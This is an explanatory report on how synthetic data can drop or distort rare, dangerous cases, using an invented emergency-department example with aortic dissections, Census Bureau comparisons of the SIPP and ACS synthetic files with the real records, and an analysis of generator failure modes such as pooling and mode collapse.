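# How synthetic training data loses rare, high-stakes cases

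## Synthetic data and the cases that are costly to miss

Synthetic data are artificial records, images or texts generated by a model or a set of rules to stand in for real data. For example, a hospital that is not allowed to publish its patients' records might publish a table of invented patients instead. Synthetic data tend to preserve common patterns better than rare ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on privacy claims about synthetic data, attributes this to how generative models are trained, which rewards accuracy where there are many similar real records and gives little support where there are few. Some of these rare cases are the most dangerous to get wrong, such as an uncommon disease that kills within hours. A model trained on the synthetic data can then fail on these cases while its average scores stay good.

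The *source data* are the real data, and the *generator* is the model or procedure that learns from them and produces the synthetic data. A *downstream model* is trained on the generator's output and then used on real cases. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) write S for the source data and S̃ for the synthetic dataset. A data user wants the result of an analysis f on S, such as an average, a regression or a trained model. The user doesn't have S, so they compute f(S̃) and hope it is close to f(S).

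*Fidelity* is how closely synthetic data match the statistical patterns of the source data, and *utility* is how well they serve a given task. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, prefer utility as the yardstick in most cases, because perfect fidelity is impossible, and is unwanted when the aim is to remove private details or a bias. But utility is specific to a task, so a synthetic file can give the correct average age of a hospital's patients and still contain no pregnant patient with a heart condition.

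*Disclosure risk* is the chance that a release reveals something about an identifiable person. Reiter's *Synthetic Data* gives an example in which a confidential file has four yes-or-no variables and only one person has "no" for all four. A generator that samples combinations at their observed frequencies will sometimes produce that combination, and anyone who sees it in the synthetic file knows that a real person with those values exists. Excluding the combination protects that person but also removes the rare case from the synthetic data.

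### How people make synthetic data, and why

A *fully synthetic* dataset contains only artificial records, drawn from a model fitted to the source data. A *partially synthetic* dataset keeps the real people but replaces some of their values, such as incomes above a threshold. *Rule-based simulation* needs no source data directly. A programmer writes rules for how a virus spreads, for example, and a computer runs them. Image and language models generate X-rays, invented case histories and rewritten web pages. *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* stresses that an auditor can follow the explicit branches by which an older method, the decision tree, produced a synthetic patient, but has no such trail to follow in a deep neural network.

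*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) sorts synthetic data by how much the producer has to assume about the world. *Transformed* data are real records that have been altered, usually to hide something, and they ordinarily end up farther from reality than the originals. *Augmented* data add to real records based on assumptions about what is missing. *Simulated* data rest almost entirely on assumptions. Assumptions matter for rare cases because they can supply what the source data lack. A simulation can include an event nobody has recorded, and the event will be realistic if the rules are as firm as the law of gravity. The assumptions behind invented patients have much less support when doctors barely understand the disease.

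Privacy was the original reason for using synthetic data and remains a leading one. Another is scarcity. People sometimes use synthetic data specifically to get more rare cases, and sometimes it helps. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) mentions rare brain tumours, for which hospitals have few images. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), authentic cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and generated case narratives raised the share to 32.84%. The model's performance improved most where authentic data were scarcest.

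Generating a record also usually takes less time and money than collecting one, and synthetic datasets can be very large. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of synthetic data for training language models, about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web text. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces a training corpus made entirely of synthetic text.

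### The proposals of 1993

The idea of releasing synthetic records in place of confidential ones goes back to proposals that the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little published in the same journal issue in 1993. Rubin had earlier developed *multiple imputation*, a method for filling in blank survey answers. The analyst fits a model to the answers people gave, draws a plausible value for each blank, and repeats the draw several times to produce several completed files. The variation between the files indicates how uncertain the filled-in values are.

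Rubin proposed treating the answers of everyone outside the survey as missing data. As Reiter describes this method, called full synthesis, the agency draws a new sample from its list of the population, fills in that sample's answers with models fitted to the real survey, and publishes several such files. Little proposed partial synthesis, in which the agency keeps the people it surveyed and imputes only some of their values.

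An agency that follows Little can choose which values to replace, and a natural choice is those of people with rare combinations of identifying traits. Unusual records have been the ones most in need of replacement from the start. According to *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024), the US Federal Reserve Board became the first institution to put the idea into practice in 1997, when it took a similar approach and replaced monetary values at high risk of disclosure in its Survey of Consumer Finances.

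The replacement values come from a model, and Reiter notes that any relationship missing from that model is also missing from the synthetic data. Releasing several files does not help, because the formulas that turn the spread between files into a margin of error assume the model is correct. If the model leaves out a certain kind of patient, every file does too, so comparing the files will not reveal the omission.

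### An emergency department with 100,000 visits

This report uses an invented example from here on. A group of hospitals holds records of 100,000 emergency visits. In 50 of them, the patient has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery that lets blood force its way between the wall's layers. Four of those 50 patients are pregnant. The hospitals train a generator on the records and release a synthetic file. An outside team then uses it to train a downstream model that flags dangerous visits.

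The figure of 50 is high, and real source data would give a generator even fewer cases to learn from. Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, searched 630,275 visits to Swedish emergency departments and confirmed 98 cases of dissection or a closely related condition, roughly 16 per 100,000 visits. Ferarrio and Burns (2026), in *Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection*, found 8.6 dissections per 100,000 visits at an Australian hospital.

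Suppose the downstream model misses all 50 torn aortas, the deadliest condition in the file, and gets every other visit right. Its accuracy is still 99.95%.

Every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. The expected harm from a kind of error is its frequency multiplied by its severity. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. To show how far accuracy and expected harm can diverge, the example below uses two invented models and invented harm values: 1 unit for an ordinary error, such as an unnecessary scan, and 1,000 for a missed torn aorta.

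| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Torn aortas missed | 0 | 50 |
| Other errors | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 97.90% | 97.95% |
| Total harm | 2,100 | 52,000 |

A team that picks the more accurate model will pick Model B, which does about 25 times as much harm as Model A. The exact harm assigned to a missed aortic case hardly affects which model is better, because Model A is better whenever one missed aortic case does more harm than two ordinary errors.

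Many rare findings are harmless, but the failures that do great harm without being noticed will mostly involve cases that are both rare and dangerous to miss. When a dangerous condition is common, a model's failures on it affect its average performance, so developers are likely to notice them. Medicine has many conditions that are both rare and dangerous. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call it a rough medical truism that serious diseases are less common than mild ones.

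An average score can hide poor performance on the most urgent cases even when a model is trained only on real data. In one test, a model trained on real X-rays to detect collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the standard treatment, and on those the AUC was 0.94. On the untreated patients, whose lives were in danger, it was 0.77. Synthetic data adds another way to lose rare cases, before training starts.

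### Why nobody notices

The loss is easy to miss, partly because it triggers no error message. A generator that has lost every case of torn aorta still produces 100,000 complete, plausible records.

The usual scores barely change either, and even the detection rate for the disease may not reveal the problem. If the downstream model finds 46 of the 50 torn aortas and misses only the four in pregnant patients, accuracy falls by 0.004 percentage points and the detection rate for torn aortas is still 92%. But the model's *subgroup recall* for pregnant patients, the share of their torn aortas that it detects, is zero. Someone has to compute that number separately to notice the failure, and a test set of real records may not contain the cases needed to compute it. If the hospitals set aside a random fifth of their visits for testing, there is a 41% chance that none of the four pregnant patients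 is in the test set.

The outside team often has no real records to test on, which is normal when the synthetic file was made to protect privacy. Kulynych and colleagues point out that in general neither the data holder nor the user knows which properties of the source data the synthetic version has kept. If the team also tests its model on synthetic visits, a patient missing from the training data is also missing from the test, so the model can still get a perfect score. Scarcity causes a similar problem, which Kulynych and colleagues describe as a circular dependency. Developers generate extra cases because they have too few real ones, so they also have too few to check whether the extra cases helped.

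### Absent, miscounted or distorted

A rare case can go wrong in three ways, and a check that catches one may pass another.

The simplest failure is that the synthetic data contains no example of a rare case, such as a pregnant patient with a torn aorta. The generator may never have learned a pattern with so few examples. Noise may have hidden the pattern, as can happen under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Or the pattern may have faded over several rounds of training on earlier models' output, which is known as model collapse. Other cases are missing before any generator runs because they were never correctly diagnosed. *Incidence of acute type A aortic dissection in emergency departments*, a study of Berlin hospitals, used autopsies to estimate that about half of all dissections of the type nearest the heart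 may go undetected. The source data records these patients under some other diagnosis, and even a perfect generator would reproduce the mistake.

In the second failure, the case is present at the wrong frequency. A downstream model trained on a file with 5 torn aortas instead of 50 learns that the condition is ten times rarer than it is. A file with 5,000 makes it look a hundred times too common, and unless someone corrects for this, the model will raise far too many alarms. As *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) notes, a synthetic sample can also match a population average and still be wrong for every subgroup, if the errors cancel. For example, if four of the 50 real patients with torn aortas are pregnant and none of the 50 synthetic ones are, the total is correct but the counts for pregnant and non-pregnant patients are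 each off by four.

Distortion is harder to spot, because the counts can be correct at every level. The synthetic file has its 50 torn aortas and its four pregnant patients, but their symptoms are wrong. This can happen when the generator leaves out an important variable. Drechsler and Haensch explain that the synthetic data then understate that variable's relationship to the others. If the generator produces symptoms from age and sex and ignores the diagnosis, the 50 patients are labelled correctly but have the symptoms of an average visitor, so the downstream model has nothing to recognise them by.

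The generator can also err in the other direction and give every patient with an aortic dissection the textbook symptom of sudden, violent chest pain. Alter, Eskin and Allegra (2015), in *Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection in Emergency Department Patients is Rare*, state that 20% of dissections come without chest pain and 6% without any pain. In the Swedish records, doctors initially missed 16 of the 98 patients, and in 7 of those 16 they first suspected a heart attack or a related coronary emergency. A downstream model trained only on textbook cases would do badly on the patients doctors overlook, even if it did well on those they already recognise.

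## What the Census Bureau's synthetic files keep and lose

Organisations that make synthetic data from confidential records can compare the two, but few publish the comparison. Staff at the US Census Bureau have published one for the *SIPP Synthetic Beta*, a file that economists have used for years. It is based on a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), linked to tax and Social Security records. The Bureau considered the linked data too sensitive to publish, so it made a first synthetic version in 2003 and released version 7 in 2018. Bureau staff have since tested a synthetic version of a much more widely used survey, the American Community Survey.

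### Building a file one variable at a time

Both files come from *sequential synthesis*. Modelling dozens of variables all at once is very hard, so statisticians break the problem into a chain of smaller ones:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a complete record. Each factor on the right is the probability of one value given the values before it. The equation is exact, and errors come in when a fitted model takes the place of each factor. For the invented emergency department, the procedure would go like this:

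1. Model the ages in the real records and draw an age for every synthetic visit.
2. Fit a model to the real records that predicts sex and pregnancy from age. Give it the synthetic ages and draw a sex and a pregnancy status for each visit.
3. Fit a model that predicts the diagnosis from age, sex and pregnancy. Give it the synthetic values and draw a diagnosis.
4. Do the same for each symptom, and continue until every column is full.

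The models learn only from real records, but each draw depends on values already synthesized. Stanley and Totty (2024) explain in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* that this keeps each synthetic record internally consistent. It also means that a mistake in an early column affects the later ones.

For the SIPP file, the Bureau's staff chose a type of model for each variable: linear regression, logistic regression (which predicts the probability of a category) or a Bayesian bootstrap (which resamples the observed values with random weights). They ran the full sequence of models four times to produce four synthetic files. Abowd, Stinson and Benedetto (2006) describe an earlier version in more detail in *Final Report to the Social Security Administration*. They arranged the variables in nine levels so that nobody could have a second marriage without a first. They fitted separate models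 for detailed groups of people and used the Bayesian information criterion to select the remaining predictors automatically from a long list.

### Where a rare combination drops out

That automatic rule is one place where the chain can lose a rare combination. Under the criterion, a predictor enters the model only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty that grows with the number of records.

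Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 emergency visits are by pregnant patients, and four of those patients (0.4%) have a torn aorta. Among the other 99,000 visits there are 46 cases (less than 0.05%), so the rate is more than eight times as high among pregnant patients. An ordinary significance test would detect this difference (p ≈ 0.002). But the criterion measures improvement in fit as twice the gain in log-likelihood, and adding pregnancy to a model with no other predictors improves the fit by 9.9. That is less than the penalty of ln(100,000), or 11.5, so the criterion leaves pregnancy out.

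The generator now gives pregnant patients the same risk of a torn aorta as everyone else, 1 in 2,000. Among 1,000 synthetic pregnant patients, it produces an average of 0.5 cases instead of four, and it has a 61% chance of producing none. Four files would contain about two pregnant patients with torn aortas in total, instead of 16. Anyone who checks the columns separately will see nothing wrong, because each file still has about 1,000 pregnancies and about 50 torn aortas.

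A statistician who knows about the link can force pregnancy into the model or fit a separate model for pregnant patients, but the separate model would have to learn their symptoms from four people.

For the American Community Survey, the Bureau's researchers use decision trees instead of regressions. A tree sorts the real records into small groups, called leaves, using a series of questions such as whether a person is over 40. A synthetic record goes through the same questions and takes a value at random from the leaf it reaches. Trees can find combinations that nobody thought to specify, which is an advantage over a regression with a fixed list of terms. But a tree has to stop splitting at some point, usually when the leaves get small. If one leaf holds all women of childbearing age and the tree never splits on pregnancy, synthetic records drawn from that leaf will show torn aortas at the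 same rate in pregnant and non-pregnant women.

In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Totty and Dajani start the chain with geography. They draw each synthetic record's location from the real ones with replacement, so the same location can come up repeatedly or not at all. If the synthetic file has as many records as the real one, a place with a single respondent has a 37% chance of never coming up.

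In the other step, the researchers synthesise a few important "stub variables" for the whole household together, such as the ages of the householder, spouse and children. They synthesise the rest of each person's record separately because the data are too sparse to do everything jointly. A link between, say, one spouse's disability and the other's working hours will survive only to the extent that the stub variables capture it.

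### The SIPP file against the real records

In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty of the Census Bureau ran the same analyses on the synthetic and confidential SIPP files, which each cover about 783,000 people. They calculated more than 500 statistics, all involving earnings, and repeated several published economics papers. For each statistic, they took the difference between the synthetic and real values as a percentage of the real value. The median difference was 8% for descriptive statistics, such as averages and counts, and 24% for regression results. The regression figure falls to 12% without one badly reproduced analysis of disability insurance.

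Median earnings were almost identical in the two files, but means were less accurate. A few very high earners can shift a mean while hardly affecting a median, and synthesis tends to alter extreme values. The synthetic file kept the unusual earners but distorted their numbers, and not always by making them less extreme. Stanley and Totty found that the average variation in a person's earnings over the years was about twice as high in the synthetic file. In one regression, people with advanced degrees earned more than people who had not finished high school by 328% in the real data and 453% in the synthetic data.

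Economists often care most about whether an effect exists and in which direction it goes. The synthetic and real estimates had the same sign 79% of the time. Stanley and Totty also compared the statistical conclusions, meaning whether an effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant, for 94 regression estimates:

| Result in the synthetic file | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
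| Same conclusion as the real data | 59 | 63% |
| Real effect no longer significant | 31 | 33% |
| Significant effect that the real data do not support | 2 | 2% |
| Significant effect in the opposite direction | 2 | 2% |

Stanley and Totty find it reassuring that false and reversed effects are rare. This matters to an economist who wants to avoid publishing false results, but it is less reassuring for someone training a model to detect danger, because nearly all the errors are real relationships that faded in the synthetic data. A model can't learn a warning sign that has faded from its training data.

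#### Confidence-interval overlap

A stricter comparison uses *confidence intervals*, the ranges statisticians put around estimates to express uncertainty. One way to measure *confidence-interval overlap* is by the share of the real-data interval that the synthetic-data interval covers. If the interval for an effect is 2% to 4% in the real data and 3% to 7% in the synthetic data, the overlap is half.

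In the SIPP file, the real and synthetic 95% intervals overlapped by an average of 33%. They overlapped at all only 52% of the time, and the synthetic interval contained the real estimate only 35% of the time, far less often than a user would expect from a 95% interval. The synthetic intervals were also about twice as wide as the real ones, which should have made them more likely to contain the real estimate. They were wider because the formula accounts for the randomness of the synthesis, but it doesn't account for relationships missing from the models.

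This measure can be too strict. In a very large sample, intervals are so narrow that those of two estimates may not overlap even when the difference between the estimates is too small to matter. Stanley and Totty therefore consider sign and significance more useful for people who will later check their results on the real data.

#### Which results failed

The disability analysis tracked the share of people with any earnings before and after they became disabled. In the real data, that share falls steeply when the disability begins, and the fall is largest for people who received benefits on their first application. In the synthetic data, the decline is gradual and the groups differ much less. A simpler version of the analysis gave an effect more than ten times as large in the real data as in the synthetic data.

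Stanley and Totty's explanation is that a small error in a synthetic record can put a person in the wrong category. If someone earned nothing and the synthetic record shows $5, the amount is almost right, but the person now counts as employed. If the generator moves a successful application from the first attempt to the second, the person ends up in the wrong group. Diagnoses are categories too, so even a small error records the wrong disease.

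The synthetic file also failed to reproduce real results when researchers added outside data after the synthesis. In the real file, a higher minimum wage raises teenagers' wages. The synthetic file doesn't show this effect, because the minimum wage wasn't in the data used to build the generator, so its relationship with earnings wasn't preserved. The outside team in the hospital example would have the same problem if it added weather records to the synthetic visits to see whether torn aortas are more common on cold days.

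The synthetic file reproduced the effect of the Vietnam War draft on earnings surprisingly well. The US drafted young men by a lottery based on their dates of birth, and being eligible for the draft reduced men's later earnings by 11.43% in the real file and 11.65% in the synthetic file. The lottery affected fewer than ten years' worth of births, so a synthetic file can preserve an effect in a fairly narrow group almost exactly, though these groups were still large compared with four patients.

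#### Is the early file a floor?

Stanley and Totty regard their accuracy figures as the minimum synthetic data can achieve. The Bureau designed the SIPP file around 2003 using regression models, and decision trees have since proved easier to use and often more accurate. Newer deep-learning generators look promising, but Stanley and Totty write that none clearly beats trees on surveys of moderate size. They also treated the confidential file as correct, even though surveys and tax records contain errors.

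The argument is plausible for the statistics they tested. But they caution against applying their results to other datasets, and a floor on accuracy for average earnings doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for small groups. They compared earnings by sex, race and education, which are large categories, and did not report accuracy by group size. A better generator could raise the overall scores and still give every pregnant patient the average risk.

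### The American Community Survey test

The Bureau already publishes a sample of real American Community Survey records. To protect people, it merges categories, caps high values and perturbs some answers. Freiman and colleagues tested whether a fully synthetic file could do about as well. Its future is uncertain, since the Bureau reads a June 2026 Commerce Department order as barring synthetic data from final public products, according to Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*

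The test used about 1,700 modelled statistics. Almost 300 of them cannot be calculated from the existing public file because it lacks the necessary detail. On the rest, the synthetic file led to the same statistical conclusion as the confidential data 90% of the time (roughly 140 wrong conclusions), and the public file did so 94% of the time (roughly 85).

This is a much better result than the 63% for the SIPP file, although the two tests used different questions and data. It has two weaknesses as evidence about rare cases. First, the 90% excludes the almost 300 statistics that the public file can't produce, which are the ones that need the finest detail. Second, the test counts an effect that is insignificant in both files as agreement. Effects in small groups are often insignificant even in real data because there are so few people, so a synthetic file could lose such an effect completely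 and still count as agreeing. Freiman and colleagues don't break down the results by small group.

The researchers also tested the file's privacy. They imagined an intruder who matched the unprotected survey records to government or commercial files containing names. They worked out which households the intruder would identify correctly. They then generated synthetic data twice, once with those households in the source data and once without, and looked for synthetic records similar to those of the identified households.

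In all three states studied (Alabama, North Dakota and Pennsylvania), most of the identified households had a similar synthetic record somewhere in the state, whether or not they had been in the source data. The share differed by at most 1.1 percentage points between the two cases. Most households had no similar record within their own local area, where the difference was at most 2.5 points. A similar record in the synthetic file is therefore weak evidence that the real household took part in the survey.

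This is good for privacy, but it also suggests that the synthetic file depends little on these households. If a household resembles many others, nothing is lost, because their records supply the same pattern. A household unlike any other can affect the file only through its own record, and the test found little sign that individual records do.

### Ruggles's objection

The best-known critic of the plan is Steven Ruggles of the University of Minnesota, who founded IPUMS, a project that distributes census records to researchers. In *The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata* (2025), he argues that synthetic census records are unsuitable for most research and policy work.

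IPUMS argues that synthetic data are poorly suited to finding unexpected relationships, because they contain only the relationships in the model. *A Threat to the ACS from the Bureau Itself*, a post on the survey's user forum, applies this point to small groups. A synthetic file would surely contain the general link between education and income, but that link may differ for American Indians in South Dakota or Asian Indians in Queens, and no model can include every such exception. Decision trees weaken this objection because they search for exceptions automatically, but they find only those that appear in enough records.

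Ruggles's *Challenges of Synthetic ACS microdata* quotes an admission that the synthesis methods then in use did not preserve some relationships between health insurance and a person's position in the household. The stub variables partly address this problem.

Ruggles also doubts that the danger justifies losing this information. Nobody has documented a case in which an outsider identified a respondent in these public records. In the one study Ruggles cites, 0.017% of respondents were potentially identifiable, and 78% of the supposed matches were wrong. That leaves fewer than 4 correct matches per 100,000 people, and an intruder couldn't tell which matches were correct.

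Ruggles would prefer to synthesise only the identifying variables, and only in records that are vulnerable because they have rare combinations of traits. This would spare most researchers almost all of the damage. But it would concentrate the changes on unusual people, so a study of rare cases might benefit much less than a study of average incomes.

### The Bureau's reply: a validation service

The U.S. Census Bureau's *What Are Synthetic Data?* (2021) concedes that no synthetic file can satisfy every use. The Bureau addresses this with a *validation service*, in which the data holder reruns an outsider's analysis on the real data and returns checked results. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Protections for the American Community Survey* (2022) describes research into a synthetic public file with such a service. Freiman and colleagues say their file is meant to help people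 develop analyses for validation.

The U.S. Census Bureau has offered to validate results from the synthetic SIPP file for more than a decade. A researcher writes a program, runs it on the synthetic data and sends it to the Bureau. Staff run it on the confidential file, check that the output doesn't reveal anything about individuals, and email the approved results. In *Synthetic SIPP Data*, the Bureau offers this service for free and urges researchers not to publish without it. The Bureau does not guarantee that the file is valid for any research purpose without validation.

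Stanley and Totty describe a study by Bertrand and colleagues of how much of a couple's income the wife earns. In the real data, the number of couples drops abruptly where the wife begins to earn more than her husband. The synthetic file had smoothed this drop away, and the economists found it only through validation, when the Bureau ran their program on the real records.

IPUMS objects that researchers who can only have their results validated against the real data cannot explore that data freely. Stanley and Totty see some benefit in this restriction, because researchers who must fix their analysis in advance have less opportunity to try variations until one gives a striking result. The objection seems stronger for rare cases, because a researcher who sees no sign of an effect in the synthetic file will often have no reason to request a check. A third of the SIPP regression estimates had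 lost a significant effect.

According to Ruggles, the SIPP file had about 170 users in its first seven years, and only about 15 had results validated. The American Community Survey attracts at least 100,000 times as much traffic, and Ruggles estimates that the Bureau would need to validate results tens of thousands of times a year. Stanley and Totty acknowledge that the SIPP service took a lot of manual work, because staff vetted programs by hand and the programs often broke due to missing components or different software versions. They think the Bureau could automate much of this work, and that more accurate synthetic data would reduce the number of validation requests.

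Even a well-staffed validation service works least well for small groups. The quickest SIPP validations take seven business days, but the Bureau warns that the process can take much longer when samples are too small. The review is meant to prevent results from revealing information about individuals, and a result based on four people may do that.

### Why a company usually has no such service

The Census Bureau keeps the real records, employs people who can run outsiders' programs, and has a public duty to produce useful statistics. A company that trains a model on synthetic data seldom has such a partner. The hospitals in the example may have released their synthetic file to avoid handling requests about real patients. When the synthetic data are texts or images from a commercial generator, another company may hold the source data and have no reason to run tests for its customers.

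Validation is also poorly suited to model development. An economist may need only one number checked at the end of a project, but a developer might train dozens of versions of a model and want to check each one. The SIPP service limits how much output each project can have validated. A downstream model also relies on many relationships that nobody has written down, so there is no short list of estimates to send.

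More simply, the hospitals could run the finished model on their real visits. But the company would have to know that pregnancy mattered and ask for the model's recall on pregnant patients, and the hospitals would have to be willing to release a result based on four people.

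## How generators lose rare cases without any privacy protection

A generator can lose rare cases even if nobody adds noise to protect privacy. The loss can happen during training, during generation, or when someone filters the output.

### Too few draws

The simplest cause is chance. If a kind of case makes up a share p of a generator's output, the probability that a file of n independent records contains none is

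P(absent) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Four of the 100,000 emergency visits in the example are by pregnant patients with a torn aorta, so their share is p = 0.00004. If the generator has learned this share perfectly and the hospitals release 10,000 synthetic visits, there is a 67% chance that the file contains no such patient. With 100,000 synthetic visits, the chance falls to 2%. The file needs about 3/p records, or 75,000 visits, to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

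A hospital sees many kinds of rare case, so a file can lack many of them. If there were 1,000 kinds, each making up a 0.00004 share of visits, together they would account for only 4% of visits, but a file of 10,000 visits would lack about 670 of the 1,000 kinds.

The source data are also a sample, so the same formula applies to them. A condition that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 visits has a 37% chance of being absent from the hospitals' records, in which case the generator can't learn it from them. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes this problem in tests of triage systems, where researchers who pick real cases at random may get many similar common ones and miss rare, medically critical conditions.

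### Pooling rare cases with common ones

A generator pools similar records and learns what they have in common, because if it treated every record as its own pattern, it would only copy the source data. Pooling gives rare cases some of the features of the common cases they resemble.

Suppose three of the four pregnant patients with torn aortas had pain between the shoulder blades, as did nine of the other 46 patients with torn aortas. A generator that pools all 50 learns a rate of 12 in 50, so 24% of its synthetic pregnant patients with torn aortas have this symptom instead of 75%.

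Pooling is often sensible because three out of four is very weak evidence. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%. Pooling replaces this large random error with a systematic error towards the majority.

Neural networks can do something similar without anyone defining the groups. A *variational autoencoder* compresses each record into a short code and learns to rebuild the record from it. If a rare record and a common one get nearly the same code, the best single reconstruction is a blend that mostly resembles the common record. *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026) notes that these models often produce overly smooth output.

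### Too few records or too simple a model

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error that can make synthetic data worse for some groups than for others. An *approximation error* occurs when the generator is too simple to represent the true pattern. For example, if each variable can depend directly on at most two others, the generator can't fully represent a symptom that depends on age, pregnancy and diagnosis together, no matter how many records it learns from. An *estimation error* occurs when the generator could represent the pattern but has too few records to learn it accurately.

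To tell these errors apart, they built artificial populations with six yes-or-no variables, one of which divided people into two groups. They drew 10 random base populations, made four versions of each, and sampled 40,000 records from every version:

- **Equal groups:** With groups of equal size and similar complexity, the errors fell sometimes on one group and sometimes on the other.
- **A smaller group:** When one group made up only 10% of the population, every method reproduced it less accurately.
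- **A more complex group:** When the groups were equal in size but one had more complicated relationships between variables, the generators that were too simple for those relationships usually did worse on that group.
- **Both disadvantages:** When the smaller group was also the more complex one, the two errors added up.

One generator, AIM, was flexible enough to model both groups, but it still did worse when the small group was also complex than when it was only small. Andrey and colleagues suspect that AIM used a structure that suited the majority. When they fitted a separate model to each group, the extra error largely disappeared.

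They then tested real American Community Survey records from five states, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. They compared the synthetic and real data on every pair of variables, using the *total variation distance*, which is the share of records that would have to change for the two distributions to match. These are the average distances, in percent, for generators without privacy noise:

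| Generator | White men, one model for everyone | Black men, one model for everyone | White men, separate models | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST (a simple tree of relationships) | 7.55 | 16.04 | 4.81 | 6.91 |
| GreedyBayes, up to two direct influences per variable | 5.69 | 15.58 | 3.38 | 4.52 |
| GreedyBayes, up to four | 3.25 | 10.06 | 1.48 | 4.01 |
| AIM | 3.17 | 12.03 | 1.55 | 2.98 |

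Most of the error for Black men came from sharing a model with a much larger group, not from a shortage of records. AIM's error fell from 12% to 3% when a separate model learned from the same Black men's records.

Separate models are not a general solution, though. The smaller groups in this test still had roughly 18,000 training records each, while the hospital example had only four pregnant patients with torn aortas. A closer match also didn't guarantee a better classifier. With MST, classifiers trained on synthetic data from a single shared model had an AUC for Black men 8 points lower than classifiers trained on real data. With separate models, it was 16 points lower.

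### Training that allows gaps

Some generators drop whole kinds of record because their training barely penalises the omission. The best-known examples are *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which consist of two neural networks. The generator produces artificial records, and the discriminator classifies records as real or artificial. Training rewards the generator for producing records that the discriminator classifies as real.

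This rewards the generator for making each record convincing, but doesn't directly require the records to cover every kind of real case. Researchers call a cluster of similar records a *mode*, and they call losing one *mode dropping* or *mode collapse*. *Inclusive GAN* (2020) explains that each generated sample can move towards any mode, but nothing ensures that every mode gets a sample. Minority groups are the most likely to end up with none.

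Training does little to restore a missing mode because, as *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) explains, the generator rarely produces samples near it and so gets few signals that would pull them there. Most of its samples are near a large mode, and training pulls them closer to it.

Even the best possible discriminator would hardly help a generator learn very rare cases. Suppose a generator reproduces the emergency visits exactly, except that it leaves out the pregnant patients with torn aortas. Given an equal mix of real and synthetic records, a discriminator built from the exact distributions of both would classify only 50.002% of the records correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

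The older method of training generators, *maximum likelihood*, adjusts the model to make the real records as probable as possible. A model that gives any real record a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) therefore argues that this method effectively rules out mode dropping. But the penalty for making a case much too rare is small. If the model makes the four pregnant patients ten times too rare, its total log-likelihood over 100,000 records falls by only 4 × ln(10), or about 9. A small improvement in how the model describes sprained ankles could easily outweigh that loss.

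*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) found mode dropping in images by comparing the objects in real photographs of churches with those in a GAN's output. The generator had dropped people, cars and fences. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the generators in this research tended to leave such objects out completely instead of drawing them badly. Someone looking through the generated churches would therefore see no obvious mistakes.

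When a generator loses rare cases from tabular data, the usual sign is that a minority category disappears, as Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*. A combination of categories can also disappear, even when each category in it survives.

Yavo and colleagues consider diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, promising for avoiding mode collapse, but these models can still have trouble with rare cases. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) warns that TabSyn, a diffusion model for tables, may struggle to generate records of borrowers with extremely low credit scores because the diffusion process focuses on the bulk of the data.

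### Why extreme values come out too small

Many generators use a neural network to turn random noise, usually drawn from a normal distribution, into data. Mathematicians have proved a limit on how often such generators can produce very large values.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Insurance claims and earthquake magnitudes are standard examples. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A function is *Lipschitz* if, for some constant M, changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most M times that amount. Standard neural networks are Lipschitz.

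Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz function of light-tailed noise is always light-tailed. The reason is that an extreme output requires an extreme input:

|T(z)| ≤ |T(0)| + M|z|

P(|T(Z)| > t) ≤ P(|Z| > (t − |T(0)|) / M)

The first line follows from the Lipschitz condition. By the second line, the output can exceed t only if the noise Z exceeds a threshold that grows in proportion to t. The network can stretch the noise by a factor of M, but stretching doesn't make a light tail heavy. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly, so for large enough t it is much larger than a light one.

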